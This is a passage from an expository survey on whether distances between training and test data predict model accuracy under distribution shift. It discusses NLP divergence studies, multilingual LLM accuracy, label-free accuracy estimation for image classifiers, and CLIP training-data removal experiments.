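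Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether each dataset was a separate domain, by testing whether its texts lay closer to each other than to texts in a neighbouring dataset. For almost every measure and task, they were no closer or only barely closer. A single divergence score for two datasets may therefore hide many target texts that closely resemble the source.

### The score from which the drop is measured

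Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, repeated the test of Jensen-Shannon divergence on seven tasks. They measured each drop in two ways. The *source drop* is the model's score in its source domain minus its score in the target domain. The *target drop* is the score of a model trained and tested in the target domain minus the score of the model that came from the source. The two differ by the gap between the two in-domain scores:

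$$\text{source drop}=\text{target drop}+(\text{source in-domain score}-\text{target in-domain score}).$$

The sentiment classifiers of Kashyap and colleagues show how much the choice between source drop and target drop can matter. A classifier trained on book reviews scored 0.92 on book reviews and 0.79 on film reviews, a source drop of 13 points. But a classifier trained on film reviews scored only 0.83 on film reviews, so the target drop was 4 points, and most of the fall came from the difficulty of film reviews. In the opposite direction, the classifier trained on film reviews scored 0.84 on book reviews, slightly better than on film reviews. An engineer comparing those two scores would see no problem, although the classifier trained on book reviews scored 8 points higher on book reviews.

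Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why the source drop is 13 points in one direction and −1 in the other. The target drops of 4 and 8 points are closer together, which is one reason to expect the divergence to predict the target drop better. Calderon and colleagues found that it did. The table gives their results for fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled source examples. The last two columns show Spearman correlations with the divergence, averaged over models.

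| Task | Average divergence | Average drop, in points | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment towards each feature of a product | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Writing titles | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Writing questions | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
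| Summarising | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The divergence was clearly related to the drops in the two sentiment tasks, but hardly at all in question answering and inference. Calderon and colleagues observe that the correlations tend to be higher where the drops are larger. In question answering there was little to predict, since the average drop was 0.6 points. The domains were Wikipedia topics, such as history and technology, and finding an answer in a passage probably takes much the same skill whatever the topic. The size of the drops does not explain the inference result as well, because the average drop was close to that of sentiment analysis, yet the correlations were near zero. Inference may depend less than sentiment analysis on the words that distinguish the domains.

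A task with a higher divergence doesn't necessarily have a larger performance drop either. Inference had the highest average divergence but a drop of under 3 points, while sentiment towards product features had a lower divergence and a drop of 23 points.

The gap between the two in-domain scores predicted the source drop much more reliably than the divergence did, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.98. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap is a component of the source drop, but it also fits the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. If even the best available classifier misclassifies 17% of film reviews, $\lambda$ is at least 0.17 for any source domain. The target's difficulty therefore affects the bound through $\lambda$, which a divergence cannot measure.

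The target drop is less useful in practice than its higher correlations suggest. Converting an expected target drop of 5 points into an expected score requires knowing how well a model trained in the target domain would do, and measuring that takes target labels. Methods that predict accuracy without labels therefore use the model's own outputs on the new data.

Calderon and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, by putting four worked examples from the source domain in the prompt. The correlations with the divergence were low in every task, from −0.08 to 0.26. But they measured the target domain's divergence from the domain of the four examples, not from the models' training text, so the test can't show whether distance from the training text predicts the models' errors.

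### Cases that are common in use but rare in training

Even when two distributions differ little overall, a model may fail on one kind of input that was rare in training. Aaronson and colleagues use a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation that measures this in the worst case. With $D$ for the training distribution and $D'$ for the test distribution,

$$\rho_{D,D'}(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\ \Pr_{D'}[E]\ge\epsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_D[E]}{\Pr_{D'}[E]} .$$

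Here $E$ ranges over all events with probability at least $\epsilon$ in the test distribution. If camera reviews make up 20% of the test distribution but 2% of the training distribution, their ratio is 0.1, so $\rho$ is at most 0.1 for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.2. If $\rho$ is 1, no event $E$ is less common in training than in testing.

Suppose the same correct rule applies in both distributions and belongs to $H$. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of test inputs, provided that the number of training examples is at least

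$$m\;\ge\;\frac{C\cdot\mathrm{VCdim}(H)}{\epsilon\,\rho}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon\,\rho},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\mathrm{VCdim}(H)$ measures how flexible the set of classifiers is, and $\rho$ is short for $\rho_{D,D'}(\epsilon)$. A classifier that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the test distribution must be wrong on at least a share $\epsilon\rho$ of the training distribution. Enough training examples will therefore almost certainly include one that it gets wrong. With $\rho=0.1$, the guarantee requires somewhat more than ten times as many examples as it would without a shift.

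If some event with a test probability of at least $\epsilon$ never occurs in training, $\rho$ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many training examples there are. This is true of the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones and tested on Category 5 storms. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that it may be true of most practical cases of interest. A model can still succeed when $\rho=0$, though, since $\rho$ is also 0 for the harmless change from a red pixel to a yellow one.

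They avoid this problem by comparing the distributions only on the features that matter. If the correct rule depends on few features, and the training and test distributions agree on those features and on the ones the learned classifier uses, all other features may differ completely. The comparison must include the classifier's features because the classifier may have learned to use one that never varied in training. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. A classifier that answers $x_1$ when $x_2=0$ and the opposite when $x_2=1$ fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every test input with $x_2=1$.

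This would remove the pixel from the comparison, but we can't tell from unlabelled text which features the correct rule uses. When Aaronson and colleagues drop the assumption that a perfect classifier exists, their guarantee includes $\lambda$ again, so it depends on target labels, as the 2010 bound does.

### Data volume and distance between languages

Word frequencies help little in comparing languages, since two languages may share almost no words. A common alternative is *typological distance*, which counts differences in structure, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. Kashyap and colleagues leave multilingual work out of their survey because it requires different measures, but they mention a 2020 study that used distances between languages to predict how well models would do on new languages. For large language models, trained mostly on English, distance from English is an obvious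 candidate. Another is the amount of training text in each language, which is related to $\rho$. The ratio is low for a language that is common among users but rare in the training data.

Recent studies suggest that the amount of text available in a language is the better predictor of a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned a database of 192 structural features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than geography, language family or social factors did. The best model, GPT-4o, was right only 36.7% of the time, and no model did better than always giving the most common answer. The questions test what a model knows about a language, which it could have learned from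 English descriptions of the grammar. Wikipedia size may therefore predict accuracy because linguists have written most about the languages with a large Wikipedia.

Arčon and colleagues cite MultiBLiMP, a 2025 test of grammatical agreement in 101 languages. The accuracy of the 42 models tested correlated strongly with how common each language was in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models to form the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. Accuracy was higher in English and Spanish, the languages with the most speakers. Grammatical complexity predicts almost the same order of accuracy (English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek) as the number of speakers, which predicts that order with Catalan and Greek swapped.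 Stronger evidence for the effect of speaker numbers is that the models did better in Spanish than in Catalan, although the two languages have nearly equal complexity scores (0.41 and 0.42). The number of speakers is only a rough substitute for the amount of training text, and Pantelidou and colleagues note that Catalan is unusually well represented online for its size.

Distances between languages appear in models' internal activity. In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) turned each model's internal activity on 7,500 sentences into a probability distribution for each language, then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of 38 Indo-European languages. Grouping the languages by these divergences largely reproduced a family tree that linguists had estimated from related words. Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts,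 though some models paired Greek with Welsh.

Across eight older models, those whose groupings matched the tree better were also more accurate on XNLI, a test of inference between sentences in many languages. The quality of the match helps predict which model will transfer well between languages, but not which languages a given model will fail in. With only eight models, the correlation could also arise because models trained on more languages do better on both measures.

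Language family is also a poor substitute for typological distance. Rakshit and colleagues give the example of Norwegian, which descends from the same older language as Icelandic but has lost its case system and is now much closer to Danish. The weak results for language family in the study by Arčon and colleagues therefore don't rule out an effect of typological distance from English. This effect would be hard to separate from the effect of data volume, because many of the languages closest to English also have a lot of text online. A study could try to separate them by comparing languages like Japanese, which has plenty of text but a very different structure, with languages like Frisian, which is close to English but has little text.

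## Predicting an image classifier's accuracy on unlabelled photographs

The inputs for predicting an image classifier's accuracy are the trained classifier, labelled photographs from the training distribution, and unlabelled photographs from a new source.

An engineer may want to know which of several new settings a classifier can handle, or which of several classifiers will do best in one new setting. A score can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, so it matters whether a reported correlation was computed across test sets or across classifiers.

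### Distance, confidence and class separation

Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, forecast accuracy from the *Fréchet distance* between the training images and the new ones. The method takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the classifier's features (its embeddings of the images) in each set and compares them:

$$d_F^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

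For a single feature, the squared Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the new images, the squared distance is $9+1=10$. To predict accuracy from this distance, one fits a line to the distances and accuracies measured on other labelled test sets.

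In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. Two of the corrupted sets lay at almost the same Fréchet distance from the training images, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier was 61% accurate on one and 47% accurate on the other. Like the proxy A-distance, the Fréchet distance counts changes that don't affect the classifier's answers.

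Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the familiar photographs correctly. ATC sets a threshold, say 0.62, so that 10% of the classifier's confidences on those photographs fall below it. If 30% of the confidences on the new photographs fall below 0.62, ATC forecasts 70% accuracy. The confidences don't have to be accurate probabilities, but the share below the threshold must still match the share of errors on the new photographs. If the classifier is confidently wrong on those photographs, the forecast is too high.

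Xie and colleagues proposed the *Dispersion score*, which measures how far apart the classes lie in the new images' features. It needs no training data, so it isn't a distance from the training data at all. One groups the $m$ new images by the class that the classifier predicts, finds the centre $\mu_j$ of each group and the centre $\bar\mu$ of all the images, and calculates

$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\lVert\bar\mu-\mu_j\rVert_2^2}{k-1},$$

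where $k$ is the number of classes and $m_j$ the number of images in group $j$. With two groups of 50 images centred at 2 and −2 on a single feature, the score is $\log 400\approx 5.99$. If a corruption moves the centres to 1 and −1, it falls to $\log 100\approx 4.61$.

The idea has some support in theory. For two equally common classes, the error of the best possible classifier is at most $0.5/(1+\Delta/4)$, where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the true classes. But the Dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes are, so a classifier that confidently places cats among the dogs can still get a high score.

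For each classifier, Xie and colleagues compared the scores with its errors across many corrupted test sets. The table averages their results over three networks. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in error that a straight line accounts for, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation.

| Test sets | Fréchet distance | ATC | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | $R^2$ 0.87, $\rho$ 0.97 | $R^2$ 0.93, $\rho$ 0.99 | $R^2$ 0.97, $\rho$ 0.99 |
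| CIFAR-100-C | $R^2$ 0.86, $\rho$ 0.98 | $R^2$ 0.95, $\rho$ 0.99 | $R^2$ 0.96, $\rho$ 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet-C | $R^2$ 0.85, $\rho$ 0.98 | $R^2$ 0.69, $\rho$ 0.92 | $R^2$ 0.97, $\rho$ 0.99 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that distance is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Their rank correlations support a milder conclusion, because the Fréchet distance ranked the test sets in almost the right order. The distance was not linearly related to error, and it predicted error least accurately where errors were high. However, all of these test sets are corrupted copies of ordinary test images, and stronger corruption tends to raise both the distance and the error.

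### One line for many classifiers

Accuracy on familiar photographs strongly predicts accuracy on new ones. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on one line, a pattern now called *accuracy-on-the-line*.

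The line is straightest after a *probit transform* of both accuracies. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The probit $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into $z$, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b .$$

The table converts five familiar accuracies with $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, the values in a simulation by Miller and colleagues.

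| Familiar accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.253 | 0.177 | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.589 | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% | 4.2 |

On CIFAR-10.2, a new test set whose makers imitated the way CIFAR-10 was collected, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.997 across 1,060 models. The $R^2$ was 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 across 162 models on satellite images from later years. Training on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved models along the line but didn't shift the line itself.

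If every model falls on the same line, the slope and intercept are properties of the pair of datasets, and a distance between the datasets would have to predict them. Even then, the distance would not give one accuracy drop for all models, since the drops in the table range from 3.0 to 8.5 points for the same shift.

This is more specific than the bounds from domain divergence theory, which make accuracy on new data predictable only if the distance between the domains is small and the two accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found many cases in which the accuracies were far apart and the gap was still predictable.

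The theoretical explanation starts from two classes whose features form round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread of the clouds by $\gamma$, and moves each centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the slope is about $\alpha/\gamma$. The random movement causes a deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. A large $\beta$ would therefore increase most measures of distance between the two datasets but barely affect accuracy.

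Distance may not explain the whole gap between the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained only on ImageNet, which they restricted to the CIFAR-10 classes. This training did not favour the original CIFAR-10 test images over the imitation. The networks still did worse on the imitation, though by a smaller margin than networks trained on CIFAR-10. The imitation's images are probably somewhat harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

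The linear trend has clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer, models that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch fit their own line weakly ($R^2$ of 0.54).

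*Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that predicting an accuracy from the line requires its slope and intercept. Fitting both requires the accuracies of at least two models on labelled new photographs, but anyone who has those labelled photographs can test the classifier on them directly. If the line slopes upwards, the classifier with the highest accuracy on familiar photographs should also do best on the new ones, so choosing between classifiers doesn't require fitting the line.

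*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate the line without labels for the new photographs. Two classifiers agree on a photograph if they give it the same label, whether or not it is correct. Where accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree usually follow one too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore measure how often many pairs of networks agree on the familiar and the new photographs, fit a line to the probits of those rates, and use it to predict each network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the familiar ones. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the point for a pair that agrees on 92% of familiar photographs and 84% of new ones, a network that is 90% accurate on familiar photographs should be about 82% accurate on new ones. The method requires several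 networks, and it can fail if they share the same mistakes.

### Ten methods on 29 test sets

The broadest comparison is ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues. Its 29 datasets, two of which are text, cover corruptions, drawings and paintings, new backgrounds, new camera locations, other hospitals and demographic groups. For each dataset, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a method's scores and the true accuracies of 30 to 120 models. They count a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. The averages in the table weight every dataset equally.

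| Method | What the score uses | Average correlation | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | share of confident answers | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | agreement between models | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | predicted labels against familiar class proportions, with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | whether answers survive small changes to an image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
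| Dispersion score | separation of predicted classes | 0.47 | 7 of 29 |
| Nuclear norm | confidence and variety of answers | 0.46 | 7 of 29 |
| COT | as COTT, without the threshold | 0.36 | 7 of 29 |
| Matrix norm (MaNo) | size of the outputs | 0.34 | 4 of 29 |
| Difference of confidences | change in average confidence | 0.26 | 5 of 29 |
| Meta-distribution energy | an energy computed from the outputs | −0.34 | 0 of 29 |

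The Fréchet distance is not among the ten methods in ODP-Bench, so the benchmark does not test whether the distance can rank models. Meta-distribution energy had a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C, so reversing the score would have made it a good predictor there. But its correlation was positive on some other datasets, and without labels nobody would know when to reverse it.

Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between the Dispersion score and accuracy on TinyImageNet-C, where Xie and colleagues had reported 0.99. Xie and colleagues compared test sets for one network at a time, while Yu and colleagues compared networks on one dataset. One likely reason for the difference is that the score depends on the scale of a network's features. In the example with centres at 2 and −2, a second network whose features are all half as large would score 4.61 instead of 5.99, even if it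 labelled every image as the first network did.

The ten correlations averaged 0.71 to 0.75 on corruptions of small images and on photographs with new backgrounds, but only 0.33 and 0.16 on two sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On Camelyon17, where the accuracies do not fall along a line, the agreement method had a correlation of −0.64.

The methods did worst on three datasets where Yu and colleagues tested only the group that models most often misclassify. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. No method had a correlation above 0.7 on this group. On a group of female patients in the X-ray collection CheXpert, the average correlation was −0.25.

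COT had a correlation of −0.96 on the Waterbirds dataset, whose test group contains only waterbirds photographed against land. COT compares the predicted labels with the class proportions in the familiar data, which contain both waterbirds and landbirds. A perfect model would label every test image "waterbird", and COT would count the mismatch as error. Better models therefore tend to get worse scores. Yu and colleagues note that the method assumes the class proportions change little.

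To check whether narrow test groups always cause failure, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to single categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. They conclude that the misleading associations in the training data, such as the one between blond hair and women, play a key part in the failures.

The size of the shift explains less about when these methods work. Neighbourhood invariance became less effective as corruptions grew more severe. But many methods worked on NICO++, whose photographs have new backgrounds, and several worked on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles, even though both datasets are strongly shifted. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its shift is mostly in the inputs, and the correct answer for a given input changes little.

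Miller and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.995 between familiar accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, another imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set. This isn't comparable with the best correlation in ODP-Bench on that set, which was 0.85, for agreement, so it doesn't show that familiar accuracy predicts better than these methods. Miller and colleagues included very weak models, which make a line easy to fit, while the 57 networks in ODP-Bench probably have similar accuracies. CIFAR-10.1 also has only about 2,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which can change the order of similar models.

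A high overall correlation also doesn't guarantee a good choice among the best models. In one test on NICO++, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with true accuracy across all the models, and eight of the ten models it rated highest were among the ten most accurate. Among those ten, the correlation was only 0.46.

### Later comparisons

The ranking changes when it is based on the size of the forecast error. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes FRAP, which blends the classifier's probabilities with CLIP's, giving more weight to the more confident of the two. FRAP measures how well the classifier's own probabilities match the blend, then applies ATC's threshold rule to this match instead of to confidence.

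Across 18 groups of test sets, FRAP's forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, COTT's by 6.7 and ATC's by 8.5. Forecasts from disagreement between networks were the worst, at 14.9 points. Unlike the disagreement method in ODP-Bench, this one uses the rate at which networks disagree directly as the error rate, without fitting a line, so any mistake the networks share makes the forecast too optimistic.

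FRAP's lead over COTT is small, and FRAP was the most accurate method in only 6 of the 18 groups. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's answers with random ones in FRAP, its average error was 8.1 points, slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold rather than from CLIP.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports rank correlations of up to 0.943 for six chest X-ray models across three changes of hospital. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means the ranking is correct except that two neighbouring models are swapped. However, this is the best result, not the average, and a ranking of six models is weak evidence compared with the 90 models that Yu and colleagues tested on Camelyon17.

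### When higher familiar accuracy predicts lower new accuracy

Methods based on the line can badly mislead an engineer if the line slopes downwards, because the model with the highest familiar accuracy is then the wrong one to choose. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the line can slope downwards when the training data contain noise and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer.

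Benchmarks may make such cases look rarer than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many popular test sets leave out the shifts that reduce the accuracy of models relying on misleading associations. If so, the high correlations partly reflect how researchers chose the test sets.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an upward line can also result from pooling different kinds of examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for a subset on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set.

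According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models most accurate on familiar data got wrong. The resulting subsets therefore describe past results rather than predict new ones. In a large test set, such a search could by chance find a subset where models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse, so this reversal is more convincing if it also appears in models not used in the search. An engineer with only unlabelled photographs can't run the search, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

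## Removing similar images from CLIP's training set

One can test the effect of distance directly by removing similar examples from the training data and retraining the model, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to CLIP, using a training set of about 200 million images.

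CLIP has two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds text. Training on captioned images from the web adjusts both until an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from other captions'. To classify an image, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

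CLIP is much more accurate than models trained on ImageNet at classifying unusual images, such as sketches and paintings. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet is 77% accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs, but 28% accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes, and 40% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, is less accurate on the photographs (63%) but far more accurate on the sketches (49%) and renditions (73%). When accuracy on sketches is plotted against accuracy on photographs, ImageNet models follow a line, and this CLIP model lies well above it.

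Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but they are common on the web. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 test sketches, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 18. For 98% of the sketches, the most similar training image is in LAION rather than ImageNet. CLIP might succeed on sketches because it was trained on very similar ones.

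### Making LAION as distant as ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour in the training set. This similarity predicted accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of about 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-identical training image.

They then retrained CLIP on reduced versions of LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its internal near-duplicates. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those either most or least similar to a test set. As a control, they removed the same numbers at random. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed random ones. Removing the least similar images did little harm. Without the 100 million images least similar to the sketches, CLIP scored slightly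 higher on the sketches (50.2%, against 48.6% with all the images).

In several cases, removing the most similar images improved accuracy on two sets of digit images. If the removed images had been the best in the collection, removing them should have reduced accuracy on every task. A bigger problem than image quality is that removing 50 million images or more probably takes out a large share of all pictures of the tested objects, including many that don't closely resemble any test image.

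The main experiment was much more selective. For each test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar image in ImageNet, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that each test image's nearest neighbour would be exactly as close as in ImageNet. They did this separately for six test sets, then for all six together, and trained a new CLIP model from scratch each time.

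| Test set | Images removed for this test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removal for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.38 million | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
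| ImageNet-R | 5.74 million | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

We can learn little from the four sets of photographs, because so few LAION images were above the limits. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points. We would expect an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs to score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP's advantage shrank from about 36 points to about 31. The removed images account for roughly 15% of the advantage.

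This experiment had no control that removed the same number of images at random, but the removed images were only 4% of the data. Halving LAION-400M by removing its internal near-duplicates had lowered performance on sketches by less than a point, so having less data probably explains little of the drop.

Removing the images similar to the sketches reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.4%, about as much as removing the images similar to ImageNet-R itself. Given their sizes, the two removed groups can share at most 2.8 million images, less than half of the ImageNet-R group. Many of the other images removed for the sketches must therefore have helped CLIP on ImageNet-R even though they were not especially close to any of its test images, perhaps because they were drawings too.

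### Similarity according to CLIP

The embeddings used to measure similarity came from a CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, and the retrained models were smaller CLIP models. This could inflate the correlation between similarity and accuracy. If CLIP represents some kinds of sketch poorly, it may both place them far from every training image and misclassify them. The retraining experiments don't have this problem, because they compare accuracy on the same test images before and after the removal.

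The choice of embedding determined which images were removed, so a training image that people would find very similar to a test sketch stayed in the data if CLIP's embedding placed the two far apart. As a check, Mayilvahanan and colleagues recomputed the test images' similarities to ImageNet with a larger CLIP model. The correlations with the original similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, with 0.87 for the sketches. But two CLIP models may misjudge similarity in the same ways, so an embedding from a network trained differently would have been a stronger check. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar image.

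The limit also equalised only the distance from the test sketches to their nearest neighbour in each training set ($k=1$). After the removal for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the limit, while ImageNet had 131,000. With $k=100$, the sketches would probably still be much closer to LAION than to ImageNet.

### Removing every drawing and painting

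A sketch of a dog may be more similar to a photograph of a dog than to a sketch of a cat, in which case the removal would have left the cat sketch in the training data. The 2023 study noted that such sketches remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, part of the same group, removed all renditions, whatever they showed, to test how much the remaining ones had mattered.

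They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted images with fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture, such as most sketches and paintings, as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and applied them to all of LAION-200M. The classifiers were also built on CLIP, but they learned the distinction from human labels.

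With a strict threshold, the classifiers labeled 57 million images as natural, 16 million as renditions, and the rest as ambiguous. At the same threshold, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set from the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million images. Removing the images similar to the six test sets therefore took out only about a quarter of the clear renditions.

The 2024 study then trained CLIP on sets of 57 million images each. It also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracies on these cleaned test sets.

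| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none of its accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The set of natural images also lacked the ambiguous images, but this probably doesn't explain the loss, because the mixed set lacked them too and CLIP did as well with that set as with the random sample. The natural images and the renditions may still differ in the kinds of object they show, which the study did not control for.

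Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the 2024 results directly challenge the 2023 study, but the measurements are compatible. CLIP lost 11% of its accuracy on sketches when the nearest neighbours were removed, and 55% of its accuracy on renditions when the whole style was removed. The second experiment undermines the 2023 conclusion that CLIP had learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its data, because much of the useful diversity consisted of other drawings and paintings.

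Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the training sets differ in size, the second figure is an average over seven test sets, and removing all renditions also removes the nearest neighbours. Neither experiment removed all renditions except the nearest neighbours, a comparison that would show how far a few close matches can make up for a missing style.

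### Sketches of other objects

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025) tested directly whether training on sketches of some objects helps CLIP recognise sketches of others. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of all classes, plus additional data that differed between models, and tested each model on sketches of the same group of classes.

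| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clipart and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

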